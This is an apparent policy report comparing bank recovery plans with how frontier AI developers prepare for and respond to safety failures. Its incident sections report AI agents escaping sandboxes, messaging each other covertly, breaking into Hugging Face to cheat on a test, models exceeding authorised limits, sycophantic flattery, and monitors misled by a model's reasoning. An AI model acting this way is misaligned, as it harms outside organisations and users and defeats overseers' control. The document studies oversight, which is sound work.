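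The capital proposal is meant to make selling a subsidiary a usable recovery option. If a parent values a subsidiary at $10 billion, has $6 billion of capital behind it and sells it for $3 billion in a crisis, the $7 billion loss exceeds that capital by $1 billion. With the full $10 billion behind it, the parent could sell at any price without reducing the capital that supports the rest of the bank. UBS opposed the change as too expensive, but since it absorbed Credit Suisse, Switzerland has had no other bank large enough to buy UBS.

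## What have frontier AI developers committed to do after a safety failure?

Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have published a lot about how they test models before release, but much less about what they would do after a safety failure. A safety failure is an event in which a model causes or enables serious harm, or in which someone finds that it could do so without adequate safeguards. A developer can respond by blocking some users, removing a feature, going back to an older model or withdrawing the model altogether, just as a bank in trouble can sell a subsidiary or borrow against its bonds.

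### Five ways to correct a model in use

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made the first full proposal in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Like bank planners, they began by assuming a failure. Tests before release can miss a danger, and users can create a new one later by connecting a model to other software or letting it work through long tasks by itself. Their "deployment corrections" restrict, roll back or withdraw a model already in use.

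| Correction | Example | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or keep only a list of approved customers | From one user to nearly everyone |
| Limit how often people use the model | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Heavy users |
| Remove a capability or feature | Filter out text that looks like malware, or stop customers retraining the model | People who need that feature |
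| Forbid a use | Ban the model from high-stakes applications, or cut off its web access | Customers in those fields |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers or delete it | Everyone |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, and people use the model to run agents that steal trade secrets. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

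The paper divides the work into four stages, adapted from US government guidance on computer security incidents.

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may order a correction and agrees fallbacks with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch how people use the model, separate real incidents from false alarms and escalate the serious ones.
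3. **Execution.** They alert the government and other developers, contain the harm and start fixing its cause, while critical customers switch to their fallbacks.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer retests the model, decides whether to restore it, and finds out why its earlier checks missed the fault.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating a correction when people would be too slow, for example by filtering out a pathogen design before it reaches the user. They want a low threshold for mild corrections and a high one for shutdown, because a false alarm does more harm when it triggers a shutdown. EU banking law similarly separates escalating a problem from taking more drastic steps.

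Another of their scenarios shows why the choice of indicator matters. Soon after 1 a.m., a model begins hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, and about 15% of its answers no longer match the questions. Over the next hour the share rises to 30%. An automatic limit restricts the model to essential customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because software handles the rest. If all of those people complain, and nobody complains about anything else, users mark 1.5% of answers in the first hour and reach 3% only after the second. If only half of them complain, the limit never takes effect. A check that compared answers with questions would have caught the problem sooner.

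In the scenario, the alarm does go off, but essential customers keep getting wrong answers. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down under a rule agreed in advance. The paper leaves each developer to decide who should have that authority. It mentions Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production.

### Why shutdown gets harder

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdown to become harder once businesses had built products on a model. Withdrawal would break those products, and in some industries people could die as a result. Customers might leave for a competitor or claim that the developer had broken its contract. The developer would face these losses at once, while the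 harm it prevented would mostly have affected other people and might never become visible.

The paper proposes preparing customers in advance. Developers' contracts would include the right to restrict a model, and critical customers would keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The largest US banks had to change their supplier contracts so that services would continue during a resolution, whereas AI developers need contracts that let them stop a service.

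Fallbacks can fail too. An older version may have the same fault, so the company in the hijacking scenario won't restore one until it has checked it for the fault. A replacement that accepts only shorter inputs would reject some customers' requests.

These corrections work only while the developer controls access to the model, so they can't reach a copy that someone has stolen or that the developer has published for download. The paper also focuses on released models, but in 2026 several models broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them.

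At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. The EU, California and New York have since made some duties compulsory.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

The table compares three companies' frameworks on four points that a bank's recovery plan has to settle.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
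| Trigger | A model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, sabotage an organisation that relies on it, or automate research | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model approaches a "critical capability level", with an earlier "alert threshold" as a warning |
| Action | Maintain safeguards, publish the risks and, in certain competitive situations, delay new models | Add safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Draw up a response plan and argue the case for safety before release |
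| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| Whom the company tells | Its board, a trust that helps choose the board, its staff and the public | A safety committee of its board, and the public when it releases a model | Governments, as an aim, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |

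These triggers mostly depend on what a model can do in tests. None of the three frameworks sets a public threshold for problems that arise while a model is in use, such as how many times a week users get past the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, comes closest to the traffic light system that the EBA recommends to banks. Its alert threshold is meant to warn the company before a model reaches the dangerous level, but an unexpected jump in ability between two rounds of tests could take a model past both levels.

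Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it starts using a model internally that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

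The policy contains no procedure for withdrawing a model that customers already use. Anthropic deals with legal duties in separate documents, so it may have such a procedure elsewhere. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan for responding to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Staff would patch the weakness, or tighten the model's instructions until a patch was ready, and refer difficult cases to human reviewers. This plan is a recovery option for one kind of failure, but Anthropic called the description non-binding.

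### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a stronger promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The earlier versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards needed at each to keep the risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

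Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. The policy requires no delay if several companies are close in capability and some have weak safeguards, which seems the most likely situation.

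Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument about training new models, because competitors' models add to the risk whatever Anthropic does. It is weaker for a released model that is causing harm, since withdrawing the model stops the harm unless users can do the same thing with a competitor's. The old pledge did not cover that case. It applied to training that had moved ahead of the safeguards, so it was closer to a capital requirement than to a recovery plan.

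Anthropic has said since April 2026 that it is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It did so in November, holding back new models although no incident had forced it to, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An EU bank that breaches a recovery indicator has similar discretion, but it must justify inaction to a supervisor, who can challenge the decision. Anthropic must use its risk reports to justify going ahead, and it must get an outside review if a report on its most capable models leaves out important information. The reviewer can criticise the decision in public but can't overrule it.

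### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as the first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). It was already rewriting its safety framework. Its new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI had given two reasons for the stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: early evidence about Astra's abilities, and an incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Only the evidence about Astra corresponds to a level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had to act on something its indicators did not measure, like a bank whose board reacts to a scandal before any ratio has moved.

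OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out the new arrangements. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These require the developer to show that it is safe to continue, rather than requiring others to prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as its developers intend, and accepts that this slows its releases.

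OpenAI's rules on oversight are looser than those for banks. OpenAI says its judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but this wording doesn't specify when they must be. A bank must tell its management body about every breach of a recovery plan indicator.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls are the clearest public example of an AI developer tying a recovery indicator to an action, and they are far faster than anything in a bank's plan. But no customer loses a service when OpenAI stops a research job, so OpenAI avoids most of the difficulties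 that O'Brien and colleagues described.

OpenAI also wants all developers to share the same thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would give developers a common measure, as the CET1 ratio does for banks, but it indicates how capable a model is, while the CET1 ratio shows how much protection a bank has left. A closer match would be whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI suggests as the main test for the first threshold.

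### Incident reports and their deadlines

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice published in July 2025 sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, and Meta refused. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

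| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU banks | Breach of a recovery indicator | Two business days | The bank's supervisor |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | The AI Office |
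| EU code | A death | 10 days | The AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | The AI Office |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

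The New York department also supervises banks, and it closed Signature in 2023.

Some of these deadlines are as short as the banks' two business days. The larger difference is that a bank has to report warning signs, while an AI developer mostly has to report harm. Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday evening that someone has stolen the weights of its best model (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it), and nobody has been hurt. Under the EU code, it has until Wednesday to tell the AI Office. Under California's law, it doesn't have to report the theft, because a theft must be reported only if it results in death or injury. A bank that breached an indicator that Friday would have to tell its supervisor by Tuesday, even if none of its depositors had lost anything.

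California's law has one trigger that resembles an early warning. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

None of these AI rules sets a deadline for telling the company's own board, whereas a bank must tell its board first, within one business day. The AI reporting deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or the model's part in it, so a company with poor monitoring can report later.

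Large developers in California must publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This is the nearest legal equivalent to banks' duty to write recovery plans. ECB supervisors score banks' plans and mark down their assumptions, but no state official does this with the developers' frameworks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for large developers, defined in the law as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

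Only the EU has a power comparable to those of bank authorities. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments instead, much as the Single Resolution Board lets a bank propose its own remedy. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026. It has no equivalent of a bridge bank to keep customers' services running, so it cannot ensure that a withdrawal is orderly.

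*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes further US legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the proposal would require developers to report serious incidents publicly and let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous. A power to block releases would not settle how to withdraw a model that customers already depend on.

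### Exercises

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, spent four hours discussing how they would respond to an attack on a system that used AI. CISA held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents.

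Under the EBA's classification these were desktop exercises, so they did not test how quickly staff could act. They also dealt with attacks on AI systems rather than harm caused by a model's own behaviour, which raises different questions, such as whether the developer would agree to withdraw the model.

OpenAI tests its containment more severely, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a better test than a discussion, because the models may find weaknesses the organisers did not think of, but it mainly tests prevention. A full dry run would also measure how long staff take to notice an escape, reach someone with the authority to act, and move critical customers to a fallback. None of the three developers appears to have published the results of such a drill.

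### Which parts of a bank's plan exist

The table shows the situation in December 2026. "Missing" means that none of the frameworks and laws described above covers that part, although a company may have private arrangements.

| Part of a bank's plan | What AI developers have | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery indicators | Thresholds for what a model can do, and an automatic stop in OpenAI's training | In part |
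| Deadline for telling the board | A promise at Anthropic to report confirmed breaches of its policy "promptly" | In part |
| Deadline for telling an authority | The EU code and California's law, with New York's from January 2027 | Exists, but mostly after harm |
| Recovery options | Blocking, filtering, rollback and withdrawal, without a public plan for using them | In part |
| Overall recovery capacity | No estimate of how much harm the corrections could stop, or how quickly | Missing |
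| Outside assessment of the plan | Outside reviews of some Anthropic risk reports, and the AI Office's oversight in the EU | In part |
| Dry runs | CISA's two exercises and OpenAI's containment tests | In part |
| Authority that can intervene | The European Commission | EU only |
| Continuity for critical customers | A recommendation in the 2023 paper | Missing |
| Resolution plan | No plan for winding down a developer or transferring its models | Missing |
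| Loss-absorbing capacity | No requirement to hold money for the harm a model causes | Missing |

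## What did AI developers do when safety failures happened?

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to safety failures by withdrawing an update, halting tests, pausing training and holding back new models. The US government has also made Anthropic switch off two models. Most of what outsiders know about these responses comes from the companies themselves.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said this behavior could be a risk to users' mental health. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

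| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | Released the update to all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched how people used it, and concluded by Sunday that it was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday | Changed the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, which removed much of the problem |
| Monday 28 April | Began going back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
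| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so there was no sycophancy threshold for the model to cross. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a small trial group of users liked it, and OpenAI released it. The warning came partly from the public. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of excessive flattery before OpenAI rolled it back.

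The correction was easy by the standards of this field, because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model and had an older version that people already used. Restoring that version still took a day, since a faster change risked making the service unstable. The quick change to the instructions mattered because it reduced the harm until this more complete correction was finished.

OpenAI then said that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, would be grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was its staff's judgement. Similarly, ECB supervisors encourage banks to let staff escalate concerns that no indicator shows.

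### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran on isolated computers. The agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. They did both, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

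The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet and left each other messages | A team noticed, but its observations did not lead to a wider response |
| Saturday 27 June | A security tool detected unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
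| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal software service | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the known route |
| Tuesday 7 July | | Restarted the tests |
| Wednesday 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
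| Sunday 19 July | A security alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| Monday 20 July | | Connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and disabled ExploitGym |
| Tuesday 21 July | | Told the public |
| 23 to 29 July | | Shut down the family of models mainly responsible and locked away its weights |

OpenAI took 55 days from the first observation in May to recognise the attack, then one day to announce it. Luck helped OpenAI recognise it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

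The decision of 27 June is the most instructive. The responders had correctly worked out that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a way into the network, but they apparently had no rule that made this a reason to stop, and the run at OpenAI continued. An EU bank would have had to justify its inaction to a supervisor.

The restart on 7 July failed for a different reason. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, a sensible response to an ordinary security incident, but it had not investigated why the agents kept looking for a way out. They found another within a day. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers find out why their earlier checks missed a fault as part of recovery, and this case shows the risk of restoring service first.

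OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

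OpenAI chose the dates the outside reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their text. The reviewers said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so nobody independent has published an assessment of how well the company responded. The FDIC's inspector general had much wider access after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

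### What OpenAI paused, and what it restarted

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, according to JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI described the wider cost of the new safeguards as great but gave no figure.

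On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. It tightened the rules for working on Astra and told the White House that it would delay the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and began releasing it on 3 September with stronger protections.

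The Astra delay came closest to how a bank's recovery indicator is supposed to work. OpenAI had written the threshold years earlier, and its framework already called for safeguards during development at that level. The delay lasted less than four weeks.

Some of OpenAI's conditions for restarting research work were specific enough for an auditor to check, such as stronger isolation and automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it uses tools in training or tests. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended, but it did not say how much would be enough.

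OpenAI added a rule for the most serious kind of alert, for which its monitors page staff in safety, security and research. If those staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders to the security alert of 27 June would have been expected to stop the run, because they knew the alarm was real. This looks like the most valuable of the changes, since staff who find a real problem no longer have the option of carrying on.

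OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That figure is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

The new controls soon failed at least once. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. In November it announced that it was training such models without live internet access.

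On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' summary, internal tests found that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but not for staying within authorised limits, so the company again acted on a criterion it had not defined in advance.

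### Anthropic checks its own tests

Anthropic learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's announcement and began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first week.

1. On Thursday 23 July staff started reviewing transcripts of past cybersecurity tests. They found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all such tests the same day.
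2. On Friday they identified three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.
3. On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.
4. On Thursday 30 July it published its findings.

The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic missed it for about three months. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

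Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It blamed the earlier error partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Risking such errors to disclose sooner seems reasonable, as long as a company publishes the correction. The banks' two-day deadline involves the same trade-off, because a bank often has to report a breach before it understands the cause.

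Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what had to be in place before work resumed. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a system that detects and blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, and it moved the riskiest tests to more isolated computers. Outside testers had to commit to written practices, such as checking before every test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by 31 August, but some were still waiting for a manual review.

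Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that act during a test caught them reliably. But some that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. OpenAI's monitors could have the same weakness, since they also examine a model's reasoning.

Anthropic paused some of its work before any of this was public. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing the model learn to cheat, and resumed from an earlier saved version. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

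That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria for when each team could return to its old job. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to resume out of impatience. Judgement can still fail, since human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms.

Anthropic has agreed to a broader outside investigation than OpenAI allowed. METR has eight weeks to investigate, which it and Anthropic can extend, and it can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

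### How soon the people affected found out

In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

| Failure | From the event until the developer recognised it | From recognition until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about three months | 3 days, over a weekend |
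| Medicare portal | One to three months | 10 to 40 days |

The Medicare ranges are based only on the months. Even the shortest possible reporting delay, ten days, is several times the two business days an EU bank has to report a breach of a recovery indicator. Anthropic would have met the banks' deadline, and so would OpenAI in the Hugging Face case.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the longer delays in the middle column. Hugging Face had detected its own break-in, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not, so they relied on the developer to check its records. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation. According to The Decoder, it has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

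### The government switches off Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that cited national security and barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the company's most powerful generally available model, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards, offered to selected organisations.

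The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government believed someone had found a way to bypass a safeguard.

Mitchell (2026) explained in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. A company that wants to use a narrow restriction in a crisis has to know beforehand who its customers are, just as a bank that wants to sell a loan portfolio needs complete records of the loans.

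The government first let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime. The suspension interrupted a rapid expansion of Mythos, which Anthropic had opened to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg that access did not necessarily need restricting yet.

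The United States has no law like the EU's that lets a regulator withdraw an unsafe model, but its export controls had much the same effect, without the preparation that makes a bank's resolution orderly. Customers had no notice and no way to know what would end the suspension. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

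### Five questions about each response

The answers below cover what the companies and the government had made public.

| Response | Threshold set in advance? | Action on a published list? | Who decided? | How fast? | What allowed a return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback | No | No, but an older version was ready | OpenAI | 2 days to a first correction after full release | OpenAI went back to the older version |
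| Pauses after the Hugging Face attack | No | No | OpenAI | Tests stopped within a day of the alert on 19 July | Isolation, monitoring and unspecified evidence of good behaviour |
| Astra delay | Yes | Yes | OpenAI | As soon as it suspected the threshold | Stronger cyber protections |
| Anthropic's halted tests | No | No | Anthropic | Same day | Live monitoring, isolation and rules for outside testers |
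| Fable 5 suspension | No | No | US government | Same day | The government lifted its controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No | No | OpenAI | Before release | OpenAI had named no condition when the news broke |

Saying that "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" decided something doesn't identify who in the company made the decision. OpenAI said that it reported regularly to its executives during the Hugging Face investigation and that its safety committees reviewed the remedies, but it didn't say who ordered each shutdown. On 26 August it was still working out who had the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a restart, although it had just made all of those decisions.

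### Can developers stop when they must?

OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk, and on 6 September it said that with the summer's pause it had "put this commitment into action". A good deal of evidence supports this claim. Anthropic stopped its tests before it had confirmed any incidents, and OpenAI delayed its most important training run while its competitors continued. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

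The other reading is that the companies improvised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. A promise to respond appropriately to unacceptable risks would have been consistent with a two-day pause as well as a two-week one. Without a threshold or a condition for restarting, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept that promise.

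The evidence favours the second reading before someone raised the alarm, and the first reading afterwards. In each of the three main cases, the alarm came partly from outside. Users complained about GPT-4o, Hugging Face's records showed who had attacked it, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had published. Once managers understood what had happened, they acted within a day or so. But outsiders see only the failures that developers have found and disclosed, so the real record is probably worse.

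Improvising can work, as when the Swiss authorities set aside their plan for Credit Suisse and still ended the run. Preparation helped them even so, and it also helped AI developers. Anthropic could search 141,006 old test runs because it had kept the transcripts, and OpenAI could undo its update because it still had the older model.

None of these cases shows whether a developer would, without a government order, withdraw a popular model that customers could not easily replace. The pauses mostly stopped research and testing, and GPT-4o's users had a substitute within a day. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new models is the best sign so far that a company will stop without an incident forcing it to, but no customer had started using those models.

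## What would a recovery and wind-down plan for an AI developer contain?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide during each incident what to stop, who could order it and when to restart. A plan would settle most of this beforehand. It would also prepare for the developer's collapse while customers still depend on its models, which neither company has faced.

Researchers, lawyers and the companies themselves have already proposed several parts of such a plan. Bank practice suggests how to fill in the rest.

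| Part of the plan | Existing proposals for AI | What bank practice would add |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed failures | A shared library of scenarios | Scenarios severe enough to end the company |
| Indicators | Thresholds for what a model can do | Thresholds for trouble while a model is in use |
| Clock | Deadlines for reporting harm | Deadlines that start with a warning sign |
| Options | Filters, usage limits, vetted access, shutdown | An estimate of what they would achieve together |
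| Continuity | Fallbacks for critical customers | A temporary company that keeps a model running |
| Model weights | Legal advice on selling them | A custodian chosen in advance |
| Money | Bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act | Six months' funding for safety staff |
| Outside authority | A regulator that can block or reverse a release | An official who can run the company |
| Changes beforehand | Contracts that allow a shutdown | A company structure that an outsider could take over |
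| Rehearsals | Drills based on the scenarios | Timed tests |

### Which failures to assume

Bank planners start by assuming a failure, without debating how likely it is. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants AI developers to do the same, because their safety policies assume that prevention will work. The paper proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in response, at what threshold and with what resources. One scenario is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.

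Supervisors reject a scenario in a bank's recovery plan if it wouldn't bring the bank close to failure. By that standard, an AI developer's plan would need at least four scenarios, each severe enough to bring the developer close to failure.

| Assumed failure | Time to act | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw lets users get dangerous help from a model on the developer's servers | Days | Corrections and customers' fallbacks |
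| Agents escape their restrictions during training or internal use | Minutes to hours | Alerts, and the authority to stop work |
| The same flaw turns up in several developers' models | Days | Coordination between companies |
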